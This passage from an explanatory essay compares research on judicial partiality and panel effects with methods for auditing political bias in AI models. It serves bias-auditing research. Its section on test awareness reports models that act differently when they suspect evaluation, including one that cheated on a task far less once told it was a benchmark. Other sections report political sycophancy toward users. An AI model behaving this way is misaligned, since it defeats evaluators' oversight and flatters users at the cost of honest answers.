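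Even judges with equal strike-down rates can decide cases differently. In the donation cases, the partial Judge B and the impartial Judge D each struck down two limits out of four, but they disagreed on half the cases. A court that assigned such cases at random would find no difference between their rates.

Random assignment also can't show which judge is right. If every case has one correct outcome, exactly one judge is wrong in each disagreement. Judges A and B disagree on at least 30% of cases, so their error rates must average at least 15%. Judge A might make all of these mistakes, Judge B might make all of them, or each might make some. If the law permits either outcome in the disputed cases, neither judge may have made a mistake.

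For partiality, the useful comparison is between gaps, as it was with the justices' free-speech votes. Suppose Republicans do 10 points better than Democrats before Judge X and 5 points worse before Judge Y, who draws from the same deck. The 15-point difference suggests that one judge treats Republicans better than the other does, without showing who departs from neutrality. (Even this needs some care. If Republican cases vary more in strength than Democratic ones, a strict judge and a lenient judge can have different gaps although both are impartial.)

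### Asylum claims in New York

The conference draft of Fischman's paper applies these ideas to the New York Immigration Court, where administrative judges decide alone whether to grant asylum. To keep the caseloads comparable, he used only one court, one year (2003), one nationality (Chinese) and one type of claim, which left 2,593 claims.

Among the 27 judges with at least 50 of these cases, one granted 2% of claims, another granted 89%, and the others were spread fairly evenly in between. Luck can't explain such a range, because a judge with a true grant rate of 45% who hears 50 cases would grant under 25% or over 65% of them less than 1% of the time.

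Fischman estimates that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on between 28.8% and 51.7% of the claims. If every claim had one correct outcome, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If 20% of the claims had no single correct outcome under the law, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. The judges could have made no mistakes only if at least 84% of the claims had no single correct outcome.

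Random assignment can show that the judge affects the outcome without showing why. These figures provide little evidence about the role of politics, because the analysis does not use the judges' party or ideology. Some judges may have read the legal standard for persecution more broadly, and others may have been quicker to doubt an applicant's story.

Fischman counted abandoned or withdrawn asylum claims as losses. Applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a judge who seldom granted asylum, so dropping these claims would have left strict and lenient judges with different sets of cases. Discarding an AI model's refusals causes the same problem.

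### Three judges on a panel

Courts of appeals also choose at random which judges sit together, so researchers can look for a *panel effect*, a change in a judge's vote caused by who else sits on the panel.

Revesz (1997), in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, studied environmental cases at the federal court of appeals in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. He found that a judge's own ideology and the ideology of the other judges on the panel both affected the judge's vote, and that the colleagues' ideology was the better predictor. A follow-up, *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior?* (Revesz, 2001), confirmed the ideological voting in the court's decisions from 1970 to 1996 on challenges to health and safety rulings by 20 agencies.

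Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, extended this work to all 12 regional circuits. They collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 votes, in areas such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and campaign finance. They used the appointing president's party as the measure of a judge's ideology. These are the shares of liberal votes in the areas where the parties' appointees differed:

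| | Two Republican colleagues | One of each | Two Democratic colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |

With the same colleagues, a Democratic appointee was 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to cast a liberal vote than a Republican appointee. Replacing two Republican colleagues with two Democrats made a Republican appointee 14 points more likely to vote liberal and a Democratic appointee 18 points more likely. The colleagues' party therefore mattered about as much as the judge's own, and a Republican sitting with two Democrats cast liberal votes at almost the same rate as a Democrat sitting with two Republicans.

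The pattern varied with the subject of the case. In abortion and death penalty cases, the judge's party mattered, but the other judges on the panel made little difference. In abortion cases, Democratic appointees cast 70% of their votes for the pro-choice side and Republican appointees 49%. In criminal appeals and disputes over government taking of property, Sunstein and colleagues found no meaningful effect of party or panel.

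Panels would produce different rulings even if judges ignored one another. Suppose each Democratic appointee would uphold a programme 70% of the time, each Republican appointee would uphold it 40% of the time, and they vote independently. The majority then upholds it as follows:

| Panel | Chance that the majority upholds the programme |
|---|---|
| Three Democrats | 78% |
| Two Democrats, one Republican | 66% |
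| One Democrat, two Republicans | 50% |
| Three Republicans | 35% |

Sunstein and colleagues tested whether such arithmetic could explain the real rulings in areas where panel composition mattered. In those areas, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. If judges voted independently, the rate of liberal rulings would be 23 percentage points higher on all-Democratic panels than on all-Republican ones. The actual gap was 35 points, with all-Democratic panels issuing liberal rulings in 64% of cases and all-Republican panels in 29%.

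Independence is an unrealistic assumption, since all three judges react to the same facts. But if judges from the same party always agreed about a case, the gap would be only 16 points, even further from 35. A more serious weakness is that Sunstein and colleagues never saw a judge vote alone. The 34% and 50% already include the influence of the other judges on the panel, so they are imperfect measures of how each judge would have voted alone.

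The study also covers only published decisions. Panels have some say in which decisions to publish, and Fischman warns that this can undo the benefit of random assignment. If all-Democratic panels published different kinds of rulings from all-Republican ones, the published cases would no longer be comparable.

### Persuasion, exposure and the cost of dissent

Judges may persuade one another. A judge who hears two colleagues argue that a programme is unconstitutional, with nobody defending it, has some reason to think they are right. Like-minded judges may also push one another further in the direction they already favoured.

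Another explanation is that a judge may sign an opinion without believing it, to avoid having to dissent. A dissenting opinion takes time to write, rarely changes the result, and can strain relations with people the judge will work with for years. Sunstein and colleagues mention a common belief that judges have an implicit bargain not to dissent from each other's opinions unless they disagree strongly.

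In 1998, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller proposed a third mechanism, the *threat of exposure*. A lone judge from the other party can act as a whistleblower if the majority is about to ignore existing law. The majority may then moderate its ruling to avoid a dissent that points out its disregard for the law.

The voting table helps somewhat in choosing among these explanations. When a Democratic appointee sits with two Democratic colleagues, replacing one colleague with a Republican lowers the judge's share of liberal votes by 12 points, from 63% to 51%. Replacing the other lowers it by only another 6 points. The burden of dissenting does not explain the first drop well, because the two remaining Democrats can outvote the Republican and so have no need to dissent. Persuasion or exposure fits better.

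Republican appointees show the reverse pattern. The first Democratic colleague moves them by 5 points and the second by another 9, as one would expect if isolated judges often decide that a dissent is not worth the trouble. This contrast is tentative because the evidence that Democratic appointees respond more strongly to colleagues was only marginally significant.

The abortion and death penalty cases don't settle the question either. Judges with strong convictions might be hard to persuade, or they might think those cases worth a dissent. Votes also show only part of what happens on a panel. A lone judge might agree to join the majority in return for a narrower opinion, and a researcher counting votes would record this as giving in.

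### Beyond the controversial cases

Sunstein and colleagues expected party to matter much less outside politically charged areas. Two former chief judges of the D.C. Circuit, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, had gone further and argued that it was irrelevant to most appeals. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) tested this with a far larger data set that includes unpublished decisions. The published version (Cohen, 2025) covers about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020 and finds a link between panel composition and outcomes in types of case that make up about 90% of them.

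Much of the analysis concerns cases in which one side, such as a prisoner, an immigrant or an individual suing an institution, looks weaker. The weaker side won more often when the panel had more Democratic appointees. Across all these cases, moving from an all-Republican to an all-Democratic panel raised the odds of the weaker side winning by 55%.

A 55% rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the win rate. If the weaker side wins 10% of the time before an all-Republican panel, the odds are 1 to 9, and raising them by 55% gives a win rate of about 15%. A win rate of 30% would rise to about 40%. Differences of this size would still matter a great deal to a prisoner whose panel is assigned at random.

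Cohen finds the effect in criminal appeals, where Sunstein and colleagues had found none. The two results may be compatible. In the 1,176 criminal cases from three circuits that Sunstein and colleagues studied, Democratic appointees voted for the defendant 3 percentage points more often than Republican appointees, a difference that is hard to tell from chance without a much larger sample.

Cohen also reports that a lone Republican moderates two Democratic colleagues more than a lone Democrat moderates two Republicans, which agrees with the 12-point and 5-point shifts in the earlier study. But Cohen takes no view on whether Democratic appointees protect weaker parties too much or Republican appointees protect them too little. A larger data set makes the difference more certain but does not supply the missing baseline.

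A related paper by Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia examined whether panels treat trial judges from the other party differently. According to India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals*, all-Democratic panels were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse a Republican trial judge than a Democratic one, and Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse fellow Republicans. This comparison resembles a label swap, except that the rulings may differ along with the trial judge's party. Republican trial judges probably issue more conservative rulings, and a Democratic panel could reverse more of them because of their content. The figures are therefore compatible with both partiality and a difference in position.

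### Are the panels really random?

The federal judiciary describes its panels as random, and most studies of panel effects rely on that randomness. In *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Chilton and Levy (2015) tested for it using 10,364 panels that sat in the 12 regional circuits between September 2008 and August 2013.

A computer simulation randomly drew the same number of panels as each circuit had each year, using the share of panels on which each judge sat, and counted the Republican appointees on each panel. Repeating this 100,000 times showed what a fair lottery would usually produce. In four circuits, the real panels differed from the simulated ones by an amount that chance would produce less than one time in ten. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had 505 panels without a Republican appointee, while the simulations averaged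 442. If all 12 circuits held fair lotteries, four or more such results would occur less than 3% of the time.

The result depends on what counts as one panel. Some courts draw three judges and have them sit together for several days, and Chilton and Levy counted each day as a separate panel. When they removed repeat sittings within a week, only the Second and Ninth Circuits still stood out, and the results for all 12 circuits taken together were consistent with chance. They prefer to count each day because letting some groups sit together for longer can itself introduce non-randomness. That is a fair point, but treating the days as independent draws overstates the evidence, just as recording every coin toss three times would make an ordinary run of heads look remarkable. The evidence of non-randomness looks fairly solid for the Ninth Circuit on either count, but weaker for the other circuits.

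Interviews suggest that courts do not assign panels by pure lottery. *Are panels really random?* (2017), a blog post about a later article by Levy, reports that she interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits and concluded that strictly random selection is a myth. Courts have to work around holidays, judges' conflicts of interest and the part-time schedules of older judges. In *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, Levy argues that courts can have valid reasons to depart from randomness.

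Not all departures from random assignment have had administrative motives. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections?* recounts how Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit in the 1960s, arranged panels with at least two liberal judges so that the court would enforce desegregation.

A court that picks its panels by hand may still assign cases to them at random. If it does, all-Democratic and all-Republican panels will hear similar cases, and comparing their rulings will still be fair. Estimating a panel effect is harder, because the judges who often sit with Democrats may differ from those who don't. The Ninth Circuit's excess of 63 panels is under 3% of its total, and scheduling irregularities of this size are unlikely to create effects as large as those that Sunstein and colleagues found.

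The draw is not the only place where randomness can fail. Thorley (2019), in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, lists four "de-randomizing" events:

- the court does not assign cases randomly in the first place
- some judges have a higher chance than others of receiving a case
- a case moves to another judge after the draw
- outcomes are missing for reasons connected with the judge

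When cases move to another judge after assignment, a researcher can analyse them by the judge first drawn, regardless of who decided them. If lawyers move their clients away from a harsh judge, comparing the judges who ruled would understate that judge's harshness.

A test may also find no departure from randomness because it is too weak to detect one. Mahari and Lera divided 112,312 civil cases in the district courts into 18,355 groups by judge, decade and type of case, and only 0.7% of the groups departed from random assignment. But the groups averaged about six cases each, and a test on so few cases will miss all but the most lopsided allocations. They also found that almost 40% of judges had plaintiff win rates significantly different from the overall rate of 25%, whereas chance alone would produce such differences for 10% of judges. Mahari and Lera acknowledge that some of this comes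 from comparing judges in different places and periods.

### When the stricter judge is sometimes the lenient one

Researchers also use random assignment to study how a decision affects people. Suppose they want to know whether detention before trial causes defendants to lose their jobs. Detained defendants differ from released ones in many ways, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. But if a strict judge detains 50% of defendants, a lenient judge detains 30%, and cases are assigned to them at random, any later difference in employment between the two judges' defendants should come from the additional 20% who were detained.

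This requires *monotonicity*, which means that the strict judge must detain everyone the lenient judge would detain. In terms of Fischman's bounds, the two judges must disagree as little as their detention rates allow.

Monotonicity fails if the lenient judge would detain some defendants whom the strict judge would release. Suppose that 100 defendants include 30 whom only the strict judge would detain and 10 whom only the lenient judge would detain. If detention causes 10% of the first group and 40% of the second to lose their jobs, the strict judge's decisions lead to three job losses and the lenient judge's to four. The strict judge's defendants end up with one more job despite 20 more detentions. A researcher who assumed monotonicity would conclude that detention raises employment by 5 percentage points, even though its only effect on employment was to cause job losses.

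*Judicial Errors* tested the assumption with Canadian refugee appeals, which go through more than one stage of decision, and rejected it. Decision-makers disagreed about at least 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. That is a lot of disagreement given an average approval rate of only 14%, since two judges who each approved 14% could disagree about at most 28% of appeals.

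Political partiality can break monotonicity in the same way. A judge who is strict with Democrats and lenient with Republicans has no single level of strictness, and neither does an AI grader that is harsher on one side's essays. Ranking such a grader by overall strictness would hide the partiality that an auditor wants to find.

### Every model can take every case

Fischman's bounds are needed because a court gives each case to only one judge or panel, but an auditor can give every prompt to every model. If Model A supports 70% of a set of proposals and Model B supports 40%, those rates alone imply that the models disagree on between 30% and 90% of the proposals. The auditor can find the exact figure by counting the proposals on which they differ. Randomly assigning prompts to models would only lose information.

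However, a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and this inflates disagreement. Suppose that on a given proposal Model A says yes with probability a and Model B with probability b. One run of each will differ with probability a + b − 2ab. Two runs of A differ with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

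(a − b)²

If model A supports every proposal with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.4, the models disagree 54% of the time. But when each model is run twice on the same proposal, A gives different answers 42% of the time and B 48%. Disagreement between the models is therefore only 9 percentage points above the average of those two rates. The models could also disagree 54% of the time if each always gave the same answer to the same proposal, and then all the disagreement would be between the models. An audit that ran each prompt once could not distinguish these two cases.

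Disagreement between models is still not evidence of partiality. To find that, the auditor has to change the side that benefits.

### Where an auditor still needs chance

The clearest case for random assignment is live traffic. People choose their own chatbot, so the users of two models differ before either model answers. A developer can fix this by randomly assigning users to one of two models without telling them which. Randomising by user is better than randomising by message, because an early answer affects what the user asks next.

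Such experiments need a lot of traffic. Suppose a developer wants to compare two models by how much better each serves one political side than the other, and about half of all users are satisfied. To measure the difference between the two models' gaps with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, the developer needs about 20,000 conversations for each combination of model and side, or 80,000 in total. If 3.3% of conversations are political, as in Zu's WildChat data, the developer must sample about 2.4 million conversations to get that many. If only 8.2% of the political ones reveal the user's side, the number rises to about 30 million. A large developer could collect that many, but few outside auditors could.

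The developer should also count users who leave before rating the model. If a model annoys conservatives and they quit, the remaining ratings will make it look too good, just as the strict asylum judges would have looked too generous if the abandoned claims had been left out.

*Stated identity* needs a different approach because a live user who mentions being a Republican will probably ask different questions from one who mentions being a Democrat. In a controlled test, an auditor can attach each identity to the same prompt in a fresh conversation. If testing every combination is too expensive, the auditor can draw the identity at random for each prompt, which gives a fair comparison on average.

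Answer order matters when a grader compares two answers. Suppose a grader favors whichever answer comes first by 10 points. If the left-wing answer always comes first, the grader will seem to prefer left-wing answers. Showing each pair in both orders cancels this effect, and choosing the order at random turns it into random error.

*Allocation of graders* matters when no grader scores every answer. If a harsh grader scores most of one model's answers, that model will look worse than it is. The auditor should assign answers to graders at random, separately for each model and political side. When the graders are people, both Democrats and Republicans should score each answer, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that partisans rate the same answers differently.

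### Panels of models

Some audits, such as the study of political sycophancy, already average the scores of several AI graders. These graders are a panel only in the sense that their scores are combined. Adding a grader from another developer changes the average, but it can't change the scores the other graders give.

Majority voting alone can exaggerate a lean. If each of three graders independently prefers the left-wing answer in 70% of pairs, their majority will prefer it in 78%. Graders trained on similar text will often make the same errors, so the majority's figure stays closer to 70% and the extra graders add little. In either case, a unanimous vote does not show that the preferred answer was better.

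A true panel effect requires the graders to see each other's votes or arguments. Here an experimenter has an advantage that Sunstein and colleagues lacked, because a model can vote alone first. The panel effect is then

the chance of a given vote on the panel − the chance of the same vote alone

for the same grader and the same answer. Suppose a grader alone calls an essay slanted in 30% of runs. With two colleagues who have called it slanted, the figure rises to 50%, and with two colleagues who have called it fair, it falls to 25%. The colleagues clearly matter, and they matter more when they allege bias. Repeating this with essays from the left and the right would show whether the grader gives way more readily to one side.

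The experimenter can also separate explanations that are tangled together in court data:

| What changes | What a shift in votes would suggest |
|---|---|
| The grader sees its colleagues' votes but no reasons | Conformity |
| The grader sees the votes and the reasons | Persuasion, if the shift is larger than with votes alone |
| Any dissenter must write a long opinion | Cost of dissent |
| An outside reviewer will check the majority against the grading rules | Threat of exposure |
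| The same reasons come from a "conservative" or a "liberal" colleague | Partiality towards the colleague |

The last row, a label swap inside the panel, is the most direct test of political partiality in the table. The third row needs a cautious reading. A model has no career and no colleagues to offend, so if it dissents less when dissent means more writing, the reason may be a habit from training rather than the kind of burden that dissent places on judges.

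Panel composition is harder to define for models than for judges, who can be classified by the party of the president who appointed them. An experimenter could choose graders by their measured political positions, but GLM 5 Turbo's position changed a great deal with its role, and a model's position as a voter may not carry over to grading. Instructing some graders to act as conservatives and others as liberals gives more control over the panel's composition, but the results would describe how models behave when playing partisans, which may be more stubborn or stereotyped than their ordinary behaviour.

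The first grader to speak may influence the rest, so the experimenter should randomize the speaking order. The experimenter should also save each grader's solo verdict before the discussion starts, because a unanimous verdict afterwards could come from three graders who agreed from the beginning or from one who gave way to the other two.

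## Errors specific to testing AI models

An auditor can deal with some errors familiar to court researchers by randomising the order of answers and saving each grader's solo verdict. Other errors arise because a language model has been trained on much of what its testers publish, behaves differently under different instructions, and can answer the same question a thousand times. Several of these errors have rough counterparts among judges, which often helps auditors design checks for them.

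### Models that suspect a test

If a model answers differently when it suspects a test, the audit describes answers that users never get. Judges also know that other people will read their rulings. A trial judge may rule cautiously to avoid reversal by a higher court, and an appeals judge who hopes for promotion may avoid decisions that would annoy the president. Researchers can sometimes see what happens when such a motive disappears, as with the elected judges in their final term, whose votes mostly stopped following party money. But a judge's ruling binds the parties whatever the motive, so researchers are observing the behaviour that matters, whereas a model's answers to an auditor affect nobody.

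Suspicion of this kind, or *test awareness*, is now common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. That test measured alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not political even-handedness.

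A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, which looks inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Such signs appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. The objection is fair, because an auditor can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

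Two experiments outside politics measured the effect directly. The first, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs. With the same line, cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task.

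The second study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, which reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. The two results may be compatible, since peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Hsu and Arnesen also found that the models did worse in tests than in comparable real situations, so we can't assume that test awareness always improves a model's results.

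No published study seems to vary test awareness itself on political prompts. The closest is *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), which argues that a model's answers to a political survey depend on who it infers is asking. In one part of the study, the researchers asked six models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, and why, before asking for the model's own answer. An auditor can easily do the same. If the two answers usually match, and both change when the apparent questioner changes, the survey score partly measures the model's guess about the auditor.

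The format of a test can also reveal that it is a test. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha (2024) varied how many questions from a personality questionnaire the models saw. The study found that the models could infer when they were being evaluated and shifted towards answers that made them look better. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations. Asking each political question in a fresh conversation should therefore make the test harder to recognize than a long questionnaire would.

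A party label may also reveal what a test is about, which is a problem for tests that swap labels. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven models short descriptions of job applicants, tenants and others, varying several characteristics at once. This makes people less guarded because they can't easily tell which characteristic the study is about, but it did not have that effect on the models. For instance, human respondents were less willing to show a flat to transgender applicants, while most models trained to follow instructions favoured them. The same models still showed stereotypes in tests that mentioned the groups less openly. Weeber and colleagues suspect that explicit labels trigger answers learned in training, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to test this.

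Their party results are less clear. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, rated registered Republicans 0.44 points lower on a five-point hiring scale, so models do not always answer carefully when given a political label. The human respondents also preferred applicants with no party, and part of the model's penalty may be for belonging to any party.

An auditor could replace the label with an indirect cue, such as a speech praising a governor whom the model will recognise as a Republican. But an indirect cue changes more than the party, and it may change the merits too. It seems best to run both versions and treat a large difference between their results as a warning.

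For test awareness itself, the auditor can run the same mirrored requests with several different opening lines:

| Opening line | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | The ordinary audit |
| An irrelevant sentence of similar length | Shows the effect of adding any text |
| "This is a test" | Effect of announcing a test |
| "This is a test of political even-handedness" | Effect of the correct purpose |
| "This is a test of spelling" | Effect of a wrong purpose |

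The test compares the gap in response quality between left-wing and right-wing requests across the five conditions. If the gap is 2 points when the prompt names political even-handedness and 9 points after the irrelevant sentence, the model is partial in a way that an obvious political test would miss. If all five gaps are the same, the result is less conclusive, because the model may have suspected a test every time. Prompts that closely follow real users' messages make this suspicion less likely.

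### Remembered rulings and published questions

Unlike a judge deciding a new appeal, a model trained on court opinions, textbooks and news may already have seen the result of any well-known case, so its "vote" may be recalled from its training data. A model that repeated every known outcome would always vote with the majority, which would make it look like a justice near the middle of the Court, however it would vote on an unfamiliar case.

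One check uses *cases decided after training*. Suppose a model matches the Supreme Court's outcome in 85% of older cases and 65% of cases decided after its training data ends. Recall may explain the drop, but the newer cases may also have been harder. Testing a second model whose training ended earlier helps separate these explanations. If the newer model beats the older one by 5 points on cases that both or neither could have read, and by 20 points on cases that only the newer one could have read, the extra 15 points are probably due to recall. The auditor has to turn off web search, or the model can look up the ruling. Because the Supreme Court decides few cases, the larger dockets of the courts of appeals are more useful. With 80 cases and a match rate of about 70%, the standard error is 5 points.

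The other check uses *altered facts*. In *Citizens United*, the Court struck down limits on what companies and unions spend independently on elections, but it left in place the ban on companies giving money directly to federal candidates. An auditor can rewrite the case so that the group gives its money to a candidate. A model that still strikes down the law may be repeating the famous outcome from memory. It may also be bad at election law, so the auditor should make similar changes to obscure cases. A model that handles the changed facts in obscure cases but not in famous ones is probably relying on memory for the famous ones. The auditor can also change only names, dates and places, which should leave the outcome the same.

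Political questionnaires have been online for years, so models may have seen them in training. Partly to keep models from relying on the original questions, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, expanded a 20-question test from 1996 to 200 questions. They showed models left-wing or right-wing example answers and measured how far the models' own answers moved. Then they inverted the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer. Most models moved more than before, and in the opposite direction from the one expected. The exceptions were Gemma and the GPT-5 models.

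Bianchi and colleagues think the models may have recognised the original style of question. A simpler explanation would be that the models tend to answer "yes" or "no" largely regardless of content, so inverting the questions reverses their apparent politics. The researchers acknowledge that some imbalance between yes and no may remain. The experiment is good evidence that auditors should ask every question in both directions, but weaker evidence of memorisation.

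Publishing an audit's prompts, as Anthropic did, lets outsiders check the work, but the prompts can then end up in later models' training data. To detect this, an auditor can write a large set of prompts, split it at random and publish only half. If later models do clearly better on the published half, they were probably trained on it.

### Wording, role and language

A model's answers to political questions can depend on details such as whether the options are marked A and B or 1 and 2, which few would expect to affect a judge. Röttger and colleagues' 2024 paper *Political compass or spinning arrow?* found that models give different answers when forced to choose an option than when writing freely. The title refers to the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis.

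Later studies measured how much each detail of a test affects the score. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that the phrasing of the prompt significantly changed the scores, while standard settings for generating text had little effect. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other features for each model. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Asking a model to explain its view before choosing an option also moved the score.

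Debevc and colleagues also worked out how the website turns answers into scores, which shows why a central score can be misleading. They reversed the order and labels of the options and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the first option, or picks at random, ends up at zero. The smallest models did land near zero, probably because they were barely responding to the statements. Scores from single runs of random answers vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis, judging by the researchers' figures. A model answering at random could therefore easily score −2 in one run and look mildly left-wing.

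An auditor can tell moderation from noise by counting how many of a model's answers point in the same political direction. Random answers split evenly. A model with a real lean will favor one side under most wordings, and a moderate model should give mild answers that stay the same when the wording changes.

The role assigned in a prompt can matter more than the wording, as GLM 5 Turbo's changing position as judge, legislator and voter suggested. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas, each with a background and interests. Before any political label was added, the answers of the 7–8 billion parameter models covered 14% to 35% of the political map across personas, and those of the largest models covered up to 49%. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended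 direction, but a left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics.

Bianchi and colleagues found that telling a model in its system prompt to answer as a left-wing or right-wing consultant had little effect on most models, while including a few example political answers in the user's message had a substantial effect. The shift grew as they increased the number of examples from one to nine. An auditor who tests only the system prompt could therefore conclude that a model's political answers are stable when a user can shift them with a few examples.

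For language, Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had four models write about 60 political issues in English and Chinese. These are the shares of answers on China-related issues that were entirely favourable:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 6.3% | 29.5% |

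Overall, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than whether the developer was American or Chinese, although the developer's country seemed to matter more on US-related issues. Some of the language effect may come from translation. "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" was among the issues with the largest differences, and the English phrase suggests covert manipulation more strongly than a literal Chinese version does. Before testing, bilingual readers from different political sides should check that the two versions are equally loaded. Even then, an audit in English is poor evidence about the answers a Spanish-speaking voter gets.

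No single wording is correct, so the auditor should choose a range of reasonable wordings in advance and report the spread of results as well as the average. If a model favours the left under half the wordings and the right under the other half, its average can look neutral even though users will notice the slant in individual answers.

### A model that agrees with whoever asks

Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A model that agrees with users on both political sides can look perfectly balanced when its answers are averaged. A judge who agreed with each party in turn would soon contradict himself, because judges hear both sides in the same case, whereas a chatbot usually hears from one side at a time.

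Suppose Ana supports a higher minimum wage and Ben opposes it. Each tells a model their view, then asks it to mark the same two essays out of 10.

| | Essay for the increase | Essay against the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's conversation | 9 | 5 |
| Ben's conversation | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 7 |

An auditor who averages over users will find no lean, because both essays average 7. But in each conversation the model rates one essay 4 points higher because that essay takes the user's side, which is partiality. Ana and Ben will both think the evidence favours them.

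Two numbers describe this better than one. Let g be the mark for the essay against the increase minus the mark for the essay in favour. Then

lean = (g for Ben + g for Ana) / 2

accommodation = (g for Ben − g for Ana) / 2

Here g is 4 for Ben and −4 for Ana, so the lean is 0 and the accommodation is 4. A model that gave Ana the same marks but treated Ben's two essays equally would have a lean of −2 and an accommodation of 2. Averages from live traffic mix lean with accommodation. If 60% of users were like Ana and 40% like Ben, the average g in the original example would be −0.8, and the model would seem to lean left only because more of its users did.

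There is growing evidence that models adjust their political answers to what users say about themselves. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites work by Törnberg and Schimmel in which political audit scores shifted when the questioner's stated identity changed but the questions stayed the same. It also cites a Brazilian study in which a large set of models moved towards the left-wing or right-wing ideology that users declared.

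Users don't have to state their politics for a model to infer them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked models to infer participants' politics from their past conversations, and the participants tended to rate the results as somewhat or very accurate. It also had people rate how closely explanations of ten political topics, generated with and without their conversation history, matched their own views. This design is useful because a test that starts every conversation without history will miss any accommodation that depends on memory.

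To find the cause, an auditor can use the two-by-two design from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, in which the prompt includes or omits the user's political identity and includes or omits an opinion. If an opinion alone changes the marks, the model is adjusting to what the user wrote. If an identity alone changes them, the model must first have inferred the user's opinion from that identity. Identity-based sycophancy could be worse for a Republican who supports a higher minimum wage, because the model would be adjusting to a view the user doesn't hold.

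The natural baseline, the version with no identity and no opinion, may not be neutral. If a model assumes that anyone who sends it a political survey is a liberal academic, its answers to an anonymous survey could already be accommodating that person's views. An auditor can test for this by comparing the anonymous answers with those given to a stated Democrat and a stated Republican. If the anonymous answers closely match one of these sets, the model may have a real lean or may be guessing who is asking. The question about what the asker wants to hear can help distinguish the two.

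Some adaptation to the user is harmless. Ben may want a shorter answer than Ana, or help with a speech against the increase, and a model should provide them. Marking essays is a better test because an essay's quality doesn't depend on who asks about it.

### A system that keeps changing

A developer can replace an AI model overnight and keep the same product name, whereas judges' views change slowly enough for Martin and Quinn to model them in each term as a small step from the last. Bianchi and colleagues warn that their results apply only to particular snapshots, because new weights, moderation policies or default settings can all change a model's behaviour. Lim and Röttger mention that DeepSeek's model at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused to answer them.

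An update can have political effects even if it has nothing to do with politics. Kamal and colleagues further trained models on either politically rich or neutral text and found that the two kinds of text did not shift the models' political scores differently. A developer who updates a model to improve its mathematics therefore has a reason to rerun the political tests.

Web search and the instructions of a business that builds on a model can also change the model's answers. With search on, two users who ask the same question about a candidate may get answers based on different articles if they ask a week apart. A slant in such an answer could come from the model, the search results or the model's choice among them. To separate these, an auditor can save the pages from one search and give the same pages to every model. The auditor can then replace a left-leaning article with a right-leaning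 one of similar quality to see how much the sources affect the answers.

Auditors should record the model's exact version, the date, the system prompt, the settings and any tools, and rerun a fixed set of private prompts after each update. These prompts link versions of the model, as Bailey's "bridge" cases linked courts from different periods. The grader must stay fixed too. If the grader's developer updates it between two audits, the auditor should have the new grader rescore the old answers. Otherwise, a change in the grader could be mistaken for a change in the model.

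### A thousand answers from one model

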